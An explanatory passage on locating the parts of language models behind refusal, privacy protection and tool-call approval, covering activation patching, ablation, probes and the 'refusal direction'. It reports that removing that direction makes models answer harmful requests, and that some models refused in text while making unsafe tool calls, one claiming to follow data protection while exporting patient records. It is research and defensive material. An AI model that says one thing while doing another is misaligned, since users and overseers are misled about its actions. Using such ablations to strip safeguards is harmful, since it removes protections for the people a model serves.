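# Locating the parts of a language model behind refusal, privacy protection and tool-call approval

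## What does it mean to map a model component to a safety behaviour?

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text, one piece at a time. Its output depends on billions of numbers, called weights, that are learned during training. Developers train these models to refuse some requests, to withhold personal information and, where a model can operate other software, to hold back harmful actions. Because none of these safeguards is a separate block of code, researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of what neural networks compute internally, try to find which parts of the network produce them. A "component" is any internal part that they can measure or change separately, and a map links components to behaviours.

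Developers want such maps for monitoring and for tracing faults. Lindsey (2026), who works at the model developer Anthropic, reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that newer models solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading the output may catch less. He adds that investigations of misbehaviour often depend on what happened inside the model when it acted. Auditors may need to find habits that a model picked up during fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower set of texts, and that ordinary testing does not reveal. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, helped an auditor find such habits by comparing individual units of fine-tuned models with the same units in the originals. Users and the firms that deploy models mostly rely on what the model writes, which can mislead. *Before Retrieval Begins*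 (2026) describes models that declined a request in writing after they had already sent off the search it asked for. A map could show whether the same parts of a model control what it writes and what it does.

### One request through a transformer

Current language models are transformers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) described this network design in terms that much later work has adopted. One request can illustrate the parts of a transformer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, to write an advertisement for cleaning with bleach and ammonia. The model refuses because mixing the two produces a toxic gas, though it will advertise either one alone.

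The software first cuts the request into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each. This vector is the starting value of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. Because layers only add to the stream, each layer's contribution stays available to later layers unless another layer cancels it by adding its negative. The vector has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. A component's activations are the numbers it produces while the model processes a particular text.

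Each layer has two halves. The first consists of attention heads, which run side by side, and each head copies information from earlier token positions to the current one. For the current position *i*, a head computes how much to take from each position *j* (call this share A*ᵢⱼ*). It multiplies the vector *xⱼ* at each position by one matrix, W_V, adds up the results in those shares, and passes the sum through another matrix, W_O:

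output at *i* = W_O · Σ*ⱼ* A*ᵢⱼ* · W_V *xⱼ*

Where a head copies from is thus separate from what it copies, and a researcher can study either alone. Heads matter to the bleach request because they are the only parts that move information between positions. Neither chemical alone is a reason to refuse, so the model needs information about both at one position.

The other half of the layer is the feed-forward block, or MLP (multi-layer perceptron), which works on each position by itself. It consists of neurons. An MLP neuron computes a single number from the residual stream, its activation *a*, and then adds a fixed vector *w* to the stream, scaled by that number:

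new *x* = *x* + *a*₁*w*₁ + *a*₂*w*₂ + … + *aₘwₘ*

The vectors *w* are part of the weights and stay the same for every text. Only the activations vary.

After the last layer, a final matrix turns the residual stream at the last position into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the software uses those scores to pick the next token. For the bleach request, that token is "I", because Anthropic trained Claude to open its refusals with "I apologize". The software appends the token and runs the network again for the next one, so a full refusal takes many passes, but Lindsey and colleagues treat the opening "I" as a good proxy for the initial decision to refuse.

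Heads and neurons are part of the model's architecture, but researchers have to construct other kinds of component. Elhage and colleagues point out that the residual stream has no natural axes, since rotating it, along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. Researchers therefore look for directions, which are vectors in activation space along which some property of the text or the coming response varies, for instance from harmless requests to harmful ones. To get features, they train a second network (a sparse autoencoder or a transcoder) to re-express activations or layer outputs as a few active parts, many of which a person can name. Lindsey and colleagues used one with 30 million features. A circuit is a set of components and their connections that researchers think carries out one behaviour.

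Researchers came to favour features over neurons because a single neuron often fires on texts that seem unrelated, but work from 2026 has weakened that argument. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron that fires in text about John the Ripper, a program for cracking passwords, and in text about the Gospel writer, and that adds "John" in both. They found a neuron contributing two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons describe a model as sparsely as learned features do. At the interpretability company Goodfire, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, removed the weakest 92.2 per cent of neuron activations on every pass of an open model,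 Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and its prediction error rose by only 2.9 per cent. The choice between neurons and features remains open, and a map of a behaviour in neurons may look quite different from a map of the same behaviour in features without contradicting it.

### What an observer can measure

Before looking inside a model, researchers need a way to measure its behaviour from the outside. For refusal, they measure the share of harmful requests that the model declines. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) found shares between 44 and 76 per cent in five open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. They also measured the share of harmless requests that each model declined, to check for over-refusal. Without that check, a model that declined everything would look ideal.

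Researchers also have to decide what counts as declining. Gupta and colleagues had another language model judge each answer, and they counted answers that complied but added disclaimers as compliance. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, searched the text for phrases such as "I cannot", at three levels of strictness. These methods measure slightly different behaviours. A component that only produces apologetic wording would raise the phrase count, even if the model went on to supply everything the user asked for.

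For privacy, the quantity is the share of the personal details at stake that appear in the output. It covers two behaviours that may have little in common inside the network. A model can leak memorised data, such as a telephone number from a web page in its training set. The weights hold that number in some form, and it need not appear anywhere in the conversation. A model can also reveal something that a person told it in confidence a few messages earlier. Here the detail is in the text that the model is processing and attention heads can copy it directly, so the question is what stops the model from repeating it. A tester has to know what the training set contained to measure leaks of memorised data, but can measure disclosure from a conversation by planting details and looking for them in the output. Cartagena and Teixeira did something close to the latter, so their figure does not measure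 leaks of memorised data. They planted personal data in the records that simulated tools returned, and counted the runs in which a model fetched the records against the rules and then repeated the data to the user.

A tool call is structured output from a model that surrounding software can execute as an action, such as sending an email or querying a database. It is easy to see whether a model has made one. In the Qwen3 models, a tool call starts with a special marker token, so Gong, Han and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, could identify the model's choice from the first token of its reply. In the 500 pairs of coding requests they kept, changing a single verb, for example from "write" to "discuss", switched Qwen3-8B from calling a tool to answering in text.

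Tool-call approval, meaning whatever decides whether a call may go ahead, is harder to define because it can be any of four things. One is the model's choice between calling a tool and replying in words, which need not involve safety. Another is the model's refusal to make a particular call because it would do harm. An observer can easily mistake a low rate of calling for refusal. Command R 7B, one of the models that Gupta and colleagues tested, called a tool on only about 11 per cent of harmful requests, but every one of those calls was unsafe. It also called a tool on only 40 per cent of harmless requests, against 83 per cent for Llama-3.1-70B.

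A model can refuse a request in words and still make an unsafe tool call, so the call needs to be measured separately. Gupta and colleagues took the harmful requests that each model had refused in plain chat and gave it matched versions with tools available. Between 10 per cent (Command R) and 52 per cent (Qwen3-14B) of these led to an unsafe call. Cartagena and Teixeira found cases in all six frontier models they tested where the model refused in text while making an unsafe call. One model told the user that it had to follow data protection protocols while it queried patient records and exported a document from them.

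A model can also output a request for the user's consent before it acts. Observers can count these requests much as they count refusals, provided they check that the model wrote them. Claude Code, Anthropic's program for letting a Claude model run commands and edit files, also shows its own confirmation prompts. Anthropic's documentation describes "allow", "ask" and "deny" rules that a user can set for a tool. An "ask" rule triggers a prompt whenever the model attempts the call, and Claude Code enforces the rule regardless of the model's instructions.

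That prompt belongs to the remaining kind of approval, permission checks in software outside the model. When the model requests a tool, according to Anthropic, Claude Code first runs any hooks, which are checks that can deny the call or pass it on. It then applies the deny rules, the ask rules and the allow rules, in that order, and the first matching rule decides the outcome. In auto mode, a separate classifier replaces routine prompts and blocks calls that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment, but the deny and ask rules still apply first. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that Anthropic made this change because people who must click "approve" all day stop paying attention to what they approve. Anthropic made the classifier the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans from 14 August 2026, according to its *Auto mode is now the default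 in Claude Code*.

A map of the model's network can't explain these permission checks. A researcher could know the function of every neuron in Claude without knowing that a user had forbidden file deletion. The classifier may well have components worth mapping, but it is a separate system from the model that made the tool call.

The software can still influence the model through its input. A deny rule that names a whole tool removes that tool from the text the model receives, as Anthropic notes, whereas a rule against one pattern of commands leaves the tool in the text and blocks matching calls when the model attempts them. Blocking alone seems to have little effect on the model's choices. Cartagena and Teixeira found that switching enforcement on reduced leaks of personal data in all six models, but they detected no drop in how often the models attempted forbidden calls. An evaluator who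 counted only completed actions would therefore mistake the software's effect for the model's own behaviour.

### Information, effect and location

Suppose a researcher has chosen one of these quantities and claims that a certain component is "responsible for" refusal. This could mean, from weakest to strongest, that the component carries information about refusal, that it affects refusal, or that it produces refusal. The parts of a car illustrate the difference. The speedometer needle carries information about the car's speed, but bending the needle does not slow the car. The fuel line affects the speed, since pinching it stops the car and releasing it lets the car run again, but the engine produces the motion. Someone who learned about cars only by cutting parts and watching the wheels might wrongly conclude that the fuel line produces it.

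A component carries information about refusal if someone can predict from its activations whether the model will refuse. The usual test is a probe, a simple classifier trained to read a property from activations. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) use refusal as their worked example in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*. They conclude that an accurate probe shows only that refusal is decodable from the layer being probed. The probe would be just as accurate if an earlier layer encoded some other concept that influenced both these activations and the refusal.

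A model's refusals can change without a matching change in the information it holds about harm. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models with tools retain substantial information about whether a request is harmful but convert it into refusal at a different threshold. Much of this change appears as soon as a tool is available, before the model is instructed to use it. A probe for harmfulness could therefore give similar results with and without tools even though the model's refusals differed.

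To show that a component affects refusal, researchers have to intervene, for instance by switching the component off or copying in its activations from another run, and then check whether the number of refusals changes. If a component only tracks refusal, changing it won't change that number. The finding depends on the intervention, the prompts and the measure the researchers used. Joshi and colleagues would accept the claim that intervening at this point changes refusal under the tested conditions, but not that the component is the refusal mechanism or that the result will hold for new jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a refusal.

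Localisation is the claim that a named set of components is responsible for a behaviour in the way an engine is responsible for a car's motion. Researchers often support it by showing that the components are necessary (removing them stops the behaviour) and sufficient (supplying their activity produces it). Both results are useful, but a car's fuel line would pass both tests if the rest of the car worked. Joshi and colleagues see the main difficulty as uniqueness. If switching off a circuit changes the behaviour, then the circuit has an effect on those prompts, but a different set of components might pass the same test. They call hypotheses that the available experiments cannot tell apart an equivalence class, and they hold that this kind of evidence can identify the class but not which hypothesis in it is true.

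The bleach request shows how this could go wrong. A neuron in one of the last layers might raise the score of the token "I". Its activation might well predict refusals, and switching it off might make them rarer. But many harmless answers also begin with "I", and the model could have linked bleach and ammonia to a toxic gas many layers earlier.

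## How do researchers find the components behind a behaviour?

Researchers compare requests that differ in one respect and rank the components whose activity also differs, to distinguish a neuron that takes part in the decision to refuse from one that only raises the score of the word "I". They then change the highest-ranked components, compare the effect with that of changing randomly chosen ones, and test whether it holds on new prompts. The procedure is much the same for refusal, privacy and tool calls.

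### Matched prompts

A researcher might pair a request for an advertisement about bleach and ammonia with a request for one about bleach and water. Comparing the two largely cancels out what they share, such as the subject of cleaning and the advertising format. Without this matching, all the harmful prompts might be about weapons and all the harmless ones about cooking, and a component that tracked the subject would look like a refusal component.

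Which part of the prompt researchers change also limits which components they can find. When only "ammonia" changes, a component that responds to bleach alone behaves the same in both runs, so the comparison can't reveal it even if the refusal depends on it. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) recommends trying a range of altered prompts for this reason. Some researchers have instead added random noise to the vectors for the key words, but *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) recommends swapping in a similar word with the same number of tokens. It gives tentative evidence that some alterations push a model into states that ordinary text never produces, which would make the results unreliable. Those tests covered models of up to 6 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

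The researcher then runs the model on every prompt and records activations at chosen layers and token positions. For refusal, the last position before the reply is a natural choice, because the model generates the first token of its reply from there.

### Ranking the candidates

The simplest way to find a direction is to average the activations for each set of prompts and subtract:

*r* = mean(A) − mean(B)

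Suppose activations have only two entries, and average (3, 1) for the refused requests (A) and (1, 1) for the answered requests (B). Subtracting B's average from A's gives *r* = (2, 0), and dividing *r* by its length gives the direction *r̂* = (1, 0). The second entry is zero because its average is the same for both sets. The much-studied "refusal direction" comes from this kind of subtraction, in thousands of dimensions instead of two.

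A linear probe also produces a direction, but by training. It computes a probability from an activation *h*:

*p* = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*), where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Training adjusts *w* and *b* until *p* is close to 1 for set A and close to 0 for set B. In the two-dimensional example, *w* = (4, 0) and *b* = −8 would work. For a new activation of (2.8, 0.7), the sum inside the brackets is 3.2, so the probe gives a probability of refusal of about 0.96. A probe can combine weak cues that a difference in means would miss, but it will just as readily use a cue that separates the training prompts by accident. Researchers can also restrict a probe to very few entries of the activation. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* searched seven models for more than 100 properties of the text and, with probes limited to one entry, found single neurons that were highly relevant to a property.

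Both methods rank components by the information they carry, which need not match their effect on the output. Direct logit attribution measures one part of that effect. ("Logit" is the technical name for a token's score.) Because components only add to the residual stream, each token's score splits into one share per component:

direct contribution of component *c* to token *t* = *uₜ* · *c*

Here *c* is the vector that the component adds and *uₜ* is the row of the final matrix for that token. If the row for "I" is (1, 0.5) and a head adds (2, −1), the head contributes 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 to the score of "I". Real models rescale the residual stream before the final matrix, so researchers hold the scale fixed for this calculation.

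Direct logit attribution measures only a component's direct effect on the output. An early head that links two chemicals named in a request may score zero if it affects the reply only through later layers, while a late neuron that adds "I" to every polite answer may score highly. The method is therefore good at finding the components that produce the words of a refusal, but it often misses the ones that cause the model to refuse.

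Two related tools apply the final matrix to a whole intermediate state instead of to one component. The logit lens multiplies the residual stream at some layer by the final matrix to show which token the model would favour if it stopped there. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that intermediate layers may store information in a form unsuited to the final matrix. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. It accounts for the layers between that state and the output by using a matrix *J* of derivatives, averaged over many prompts and positions, which record how small changes at one layer alter the residual stream at the last layer. Multiplying an activation by *J* before applying the final matrix shows which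 tokens that activation tends to promote, now or later in the reply.

Gradient attribution estimates what would happen if a researcher changed a component's activation from *a* to *a′*. It needs a score *M* for the behaviour, such as the score of "I" minus the score of a typical opening for a helpful answer:

estimated effect = (*a′* − *a*) · ∂*M*/∂*a*

The derivative ∂*M*/∂*a* is the rate at which *M* changes with the activation. One backward pass through the network gives this rate for every component, whereas changing 100,000 neurons one at a time would take 100,000 runs. Arora and colleagues used a gradient-based method to trace their circuits of neurons. Using the rate to estimate the effect of a larger change assumes that the rate stays constant, and the estimate can be badly wrong when it doesn't. If a neuron's activation is 5 and later layers stop responding above 2, the rate at 5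 is zero. The estimated effect of switching the neuron off is therefore also zero, even though doing so might change the reply.

All these methods score components separately. Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeSeek*, search for a whole set at once. They attach a number between 0 and 1 to each unit, which may be a single weight, a neuron, a head or a layer, and multiply the unit's weight or output by it. Training then adjusts these numbers, called masks, to minimise

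(change in the model's output) + λ · (sum of the masks)

The first part penalises switching off anything that the behaviour needs, and the second penalises leaving anything on. A larger λ leaves fewer units on. The units whose masks end training above a threshold form the proposed circuit. This search can find two units that matter only in combination, which a one-by-one ranking may miss. But training selects the set that best preserves the output on the training prompts, so good performance on those prompts is weak evidence for the circuit.

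### Changing a component

To test a direction, researchers can remove it from the residual stream:

*h′* = *h* − (*h* · *r̂*) *r̂*

If *h* = (2.8, 0.7) and *r̂* = (1, 0), then *h* · *r̂* is 2.8, and subtracting 2.8*r̂* from *h* leaves (0, 0.7). The chance of refusal estimated with the probe above would now be well under 1 per cent, but researchers have to run the rest of the model to see whether it still refuses.

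Answered requests average 1 in the first entry, so setting it to zero moves the activation past that average, to a value the model may rarely produce. Setting the entry to the average instead would give (1, 0.7). If refusals stop with zero but continue with the average, the unusual value may be what stopped them. Researchers face the same choice between zero and an average when they ablate a head or a neuron. In steering, they do the reverse by adding a multiple of *r̂* and checking whether the behaviour appears.

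Activation patching avoids the choice by using values from a real run. A researcher runs the model on the original (clean) prompt and on the altered (corrupt) one, then repeats the corrupt run with one component's activation copied in from the clean run. The normalised effect is the share of the gap that the copy closes:

effect = (patched − corrupt) / (clean − corrupt)

If the behaviour score is 4 on the clean prompt, −2 on the corrupt prompt and 1 after patching, the effect is (1 + 2) / (4 + 2) = 0.5, so patching the component restored half of the difference. An effect of 0 means patching left the score unchanged, and a negative effect means it moved the score further from the clean one.

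*How to use and interpret activation patching* recommends using at least one continuous measure, such as the difference between two token scores. Components' effects on token scores mostly add up, whereas probabilities exaggerate small changes near a threshold and hide large ones elsewhere. A count of refusals has a similar weakness, since it might not have changed even though the patch in the example moved the model halfway towards refusing.

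Copying clean activations into the corrupt run tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Researchers can also copy corrupt activations into the clean run, which tests whether the component is necessary. The two tests can give different results. Suppose the corrupt prompt replaces both chemicals, one head carries information about bleach and another about ammonia, and the model refuses only when it has both pieces of information. Restoring either head alone then does little, but disrupting either one stops the refusal. If the two heads instead carry the same information and can substitute for each other, restoring either one brings back the refusal, and disrupting only one has no effect. Patching in only one direction would miss both heads in one of these cases.

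### Random controls and new prompts

Anyone who disables enough of a network will change almost any behaviour. Barez and colleagues therefore recommend repeating each ablation on random sets of components of the same size. They score necessity as the share of the behaviour that disappears:

necessity = 1 − (score without the set) / (score of the full model)

Suppose a model refuses 80 per cent of harmful requests, but only 20 per cent after a researcher ablates a chosen set of neurons. The necessity score is the share of refusals lost, here 0.75. If ablating equally many random neurons lowers the refusal rate to 60 per cent, the random set scores 0.25, and general damage could account for a third of the original effect. To measure sufficiency, researchers replace everything outside the chosen set with reference values and calculate what share of the behaviour remains.

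One proposed measure, the specificity score, divides the size of the effect on the target behaviour by the total size of the effects on that behaviour and a group of others. An ablation that changed the refusal rate by 60 percentage points and performance on two unrelated abilities by 10 points each would score 60/80, or 0.75. The score depends on which other behaviours the researcher includes.

A random direction is too weak a control for testing whether a particular direction affects refusal. In a residual stream with 4,096 entries, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any given activation, so removing it takes away on average only 1/4,096 of the activation's squared length. Removing nearly any direction along which the activations are large will have more effect, even if that direction is unrelated to refusal. A fairer control changes the activations by the same amount as the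 original intervention. Barez and colleagues also list principal components, the directions along which activations vary most, among the baselines worth trying.

Testing components on new prompts helps rule out those that ranked highly by chance. If a researcher ranks 100,000 neurons with a test that an irrelevant neuron passes 1 per cent of the time, about 1,000 irrelevant neurons will pass. Most of them will fail on prompts not used in the ranking. The new prompts should also differ in wording and subject, because an accidental cue in a template will appear in every prompt made from it. Barez and colleagues suggest paraphrasing each prompt and checking that the intervention has the same effect, then repeating the search with other random seeds and settings.

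### Choosing what to search over

The same procedure works for directions, heads, neurons and trained features. A direction takes the least computation to find, since it needs only two averages. It can capture a property that many components write together, but it doesn't show which components those are. It also includes every average difference between the two sets of prompts, so a direction meant to represent harm may partly represent tone.

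Models have far fewer attention heads than neurons, so researchers can often patch each head in turn. Heads are the obvious place to look when studying how information travels, for instance from a confidential detail early in a conversation to the reply. But a head can do different things on different texts, so what it does on one set of prompts may not be its usual function.

Researchers can use a model's neurons as components without extra training, although there are many of them. In the second part of *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability*, Shone and Dunlap chose neurons by the passages that activate them and by what they add to the output. These neurons usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, though better than keyword search. They steered the model about as well as trained methods did.

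Trained features are often easier to name, but they belong to a second network that only approximates the first. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) examined 13 open transcoders and found that many features are near copies of single neurons, with closely matching input and output weights. In late layers, these copies account for over half of all feature activations. Shabalin and Piotrowski also trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting values. In most configurations, over half the features that appeared in both were copies of neurons. Even a transcoder with a million features shared only about 22,000 with its counterpart, close to the 20,480 neurons in the layer it approximated (counting positive and negative activations separately).

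It is doubtful that a feature is part of the model if it disappears when someone retrains the transcoder. But transcoders do have an advantage with narrow concepts. For 1,500 two-word phrases, Shabalin and Piotrowski picked the best feature and the best neuron, then looked at the text that activated each most strongly. The feature's text contained the phrase in 75.6 per cent of cases, while the neuron's text almost never did. Researchers may therefore need features to find a response to one particular phrase, but neurons may work nearly as well for tracing what a late layer computes. The main comparisons used base models, which have not been trained to refuse, so the results could differ for safety behaviours.

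### Do neurons mix unrelated concepts?

Neurons are useful in this search only if researchers can work out what they do. If a neuron serves several unrelated purposes, ablating it to test its role in refusal will disturb the others too. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic, and long believed that the typical neuron was one. The standard example was a neuron in an image model that responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, which *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines as a network representing more features than it has dimensions.

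A plane has room for only two perpendicular directions, but a network could represent three concepts in it by spacing their directions 120 degrees apart. Reading off one concept while another is active then gives an error of −0.5, the cosine of 120 degrees. This error rarely matters if the concepts seldom occur together. With thousands of dimensions, a network can represent far more concepts, with a smaller error for each pair.

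However, *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. For example, two concepts could have perpendicular directions that lie at 45 degrees to a pair of neurons. Both neurons would then respond to both concepts, even though the concepts' directions don't overlap.

Early measurements suggested that few individual neurons in language models were interpretable. Cammarata describes two results from 2023 in his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. In a small one-layer model, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 on a rubric for interpretability. A project he had started at OpenAI found that about 1.7 per cent of neurons were interpretable by its most generous measure.

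Cammarata, who works at Goodfire, now thinks the field misread its evidence. He returns to the image-model circuit that introduced superposition, in which a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons so that later neurons could recover it, and says nothing later in the network uses that combination. He also retrained the same kind of image model with ordinary improvements to its architecture, keeping its size and training data the same. The share of last-layer neurons that were easy to interpret rose from almost none to 99 to 100 per cent. For language models, he relies on preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B that count each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. He estimates that roughly 90 per cent of these halves have one main function, about 7 per cent have two related functions, and 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained.

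The image-model experiment is strong evidence that poor architecture can make neurons look tangled, but it can't show how tangled they are in a language model. The 90 per cent figure is much less certain. Cammarata himself writes that it changes with the threshold for counting weak activations and with what one regards as "one thing". He explains much of the remaining mixture as responses that developed from an earlier one, as in a neuron that first detected "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself". This makes the mixture less arbitrary, but ablating the neuron would still disturb its responses to both "iy" and "do it yourself".

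The companion study by Tigges and colleagues tested neurons more formally in one model. Given a written description of a neuron, a judge model predicted with 95 per cent accuracy whether a passage would activate it, but the comparison passages were random text, which is easier to rule out than text on a related subject. In a harder test, the researchers used the descriptions to simulate strong activations token by token, which undid 73 per cent of the recoverable damage from ablating the neuron. They accept that some neurons are polysemantic, responding to several unrelated things.

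In November 2026, Shone and Dunlap, who worked through Anthropic's Fellows programme, studied what a neuron adds when it fires, whereas earlier researchers had mostly studied which texts make it fire. They used the J-lens to read each neuron's output vector, and checked their readings by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. With this method, they found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the sampled cases. An automated description of when their "John" neuron fires does not mention John, so studying its inputs alone would have missed what it was doing. They also found that an output vector keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers.

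A neuron counts as a mixture only if it contributes unrelated concepts at once. A neuron that contributed one concept to a text about software and an unrelated one to a text about religion would not count, provided that it never contributed both together. The result also depends on the J-lens, which reads out single tokens and can miss a concept that takes several tokens to spell. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that noisy token positions corrupt the average used to build the lens, and they have built a version that discards most of those positions. A readable neuron is also not necessarily important. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, even though the neurons involved generally represent related concepts.

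The old and new results conflict less than they seem to, because they measure different things. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* points out that researchers have used two tests of a clean neuron, whether it fires on a coherent set of texts and whether it plays a single causal role, and that a unit can pass either test without passing the other. Results also depend on the strength of the activations examined. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that neurons were about as coherent as transcoder features when they looked only at each neuron's strongest activations, but clearly less coherent across the full range. In one case, Gemma 3 4B had no dedicated neuron for "red" in the layer they studied. The model activated three polysemantic neurons instead, but some transcoder features that combined two to four neurons did isolate the colour.

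Superposition may also be common in one part of a model and rare in another. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that the residual stream needs compression much more than the neurons do, and that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. Her argument rests partly on toy models. If she is right, a direction for refusal in the residual stream could overlap with directions for other things even when the neurons show little superposition.

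Even if most neurons are readable, there may be a great many to read. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a reply to Goodfire, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models must keep per token to hold the rise in prediction error to 2.9 per cent, the figure from Tigges and colleagues. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons kept fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. These counts cover everything the model needs to predict a token, so a circuit for one behaviour could be much smaller. The error is also averaged over general text, where few passages call for a refusal, so a small rise could hide a large change in how often the model refuses. A researcher would have to remove the weakly active neurons and count refusals to find out whether those neurons matter for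 refusal.

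## Is refusal carried by a single direction?

The best-known account of refusal attributes it to one direction in the residual stream. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models from five families, with 1.8 billion to 72 billion parameters. In each model, they found a direction that led the model to answer harmful requests when they removed it and to refuse harmless ones when they added it. Later researchers mostly agree that one direction can change whether a model refuses, but they have found many other directions that also do so, and they have separated refusing a request from recognising that it is harmful.

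### The original experiment

For each model, Arditi and colleagues calculated the difference in mean activations between 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. They did this at every layer and at several token positions just after the instruction, where the chat software inserts text to mark the end of the user's turn. This gave many candidate directions. They then used 32 more instructions of each kind to choose the candidate that best stopped refusals when removed and best caused them when added, while changing the model's other behaviour as little as possible.

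Arditi and colleagues then removed the chosen direction at every layer and token position while each model responded to 100 new harmful instructions. The unmodified models refused nearly all of these. With the direction removed, the models refused far less often, and a separate safety classifier judged many of their replies unsafe. The classifier was a useful check because the researchers counted refusals by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry". When the researchers added the direction at a single layer, the models refused harmless instructions too. Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

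The side effects were small. In the largest model of each family, scores on three tests of general knowledge, science and arithmetic changed by at most 1.5 percentage points. Scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points in all five models. Arditi and colleagues point out that this test covers misinformation, stereotypes and conspiracies, which are close to the subjects models refuse to discuss.

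Arditi and colleagues use the name "refusal direction" only to describe what the direction does, and accept that it might represent "harm" or "danger" rather than refusal.

### Doses and random directions

If the direction is specific to refusal, a larger dose should have a larger effect, and a random direction should have almost none. In *Which Words a Model Fears*, Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026) tested both predictions in eight open models with up to 27 billion weights. They built their direction from single words instead of whole requests. They added either a harm word, such as "bomb", or a neutral word of the same length, such as "garden", to the end of a prompt and took the difference between the resulting activations. The direction is the average difference over 96 prompts and 24 word pairs, and it largely excludes the subject and format of the requests.

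Doses were measured in units of the average shift that a harm word caused in each model. Subtracting 1.5 units from prompts with an added harm word lowered the refusal rate by 9 to 28 percentage points, depending on the model. Adding 1.5 units to the original prompts raised it by 4 to 39 points. Halving the dose made both effects smaller. Random vectors of the same length changed the refusal rate by at most 2 points.

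In a tougher control, Zhang and colleagues scaled up random directions by a factor of 1.7 to 4.7, until they disturbed the model's predictions on harmless prompts as much as the real direction did. The random directions still had less effect on refusals in every model, so general damage can't explain the result. However, this comparison can't show whether another well-chosen direction would work equally well.

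### Many directions can pass the same tests

Several directions can each control the same decision. Suppose an activation has two entries, and the later layers produce a refusal whenever the entries add up to more than 3. A harmful request gives (2, 2), so the model refuses. Removing the direction (1, 0) leaves (0, 2), which adds up to 2, so the model answers. Removing (0, 1) instead leaves (2, 0), and the model also answers. A harmless request gives (1, 1), and adding two units of either direction raises the total from 2 to 4, which causes a refusal.

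Both directions therefore pass the usual tests for necessity and sufficiency, even though they are perpendicular and the model makes only one comparison. Every direction between them also passes, so finding ten such directions doesn't show that the model has ten refusal mechanisms.

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, found many such directions in models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. They trained directions to have the required effects on refusal while leaving answers to harmless requests unchanged, instead of subtracting averages. They then searched for cones, sets of perpendicular directions whose mixtures in positive amounts must also have these effects. They found cones of up to five dimensions in every model they tested. As the number of dimensions grew, more of the directions sampled from a cone had weak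 effects, especially in smaller models.

Wollschläger and colleagues also asked whether these directions belong to separate mechanisms. Perpendicular directions can still interact, because removing one in early layers can weaken another in later layers. They therefore looked for "representationally independent" directions, meaning that removing either one leaves the strength of the other unchanged at every layer. They found several, though each new one had less effect than the last. In Gemma 2 2B, removing several together reduced refusals more than removing one.

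Wollschläger and colleagues take this as evidence of several mechanisms, but it is also consistent with a single decision that has several inputs. In the two-entry example, removing one direction doesn't change the other entry, and removing both lowers the total more than removing either one alone. Wollschläger and colleagues also note that they trained all their directions towards the same target replies, which may have kept them from finding fully distinct mechanisms.

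Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, show more concretely what the inputs might be. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to refuse jailbreak prompts and extracted the main directions along which its activations had changed. Removing the largest of these in a late layer eliminated the refusals the model had learned. Smaller directions tracked wording common in jailbreaks. One responded to words such as "imagine" and "fictional" and made refusal less likely, while another responded to mentions of ChatGPT, which are typical of role-play prompts, and made refusal more likely. Removing one small direction stopped the model from refusing one family of jailbreaks but not others. This method can only find what the fine-tuning changed, so it would miss any existing ability to detect harm.

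*Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (2026) reports that in Qwen3 8B, removing the other directions without also removing the first had much less effect. Adding the third or fourth direction did not meaningfully increase refusals, though the paper does not rule out an implementation mistake as the cause.

### One control for different kinds of refusal

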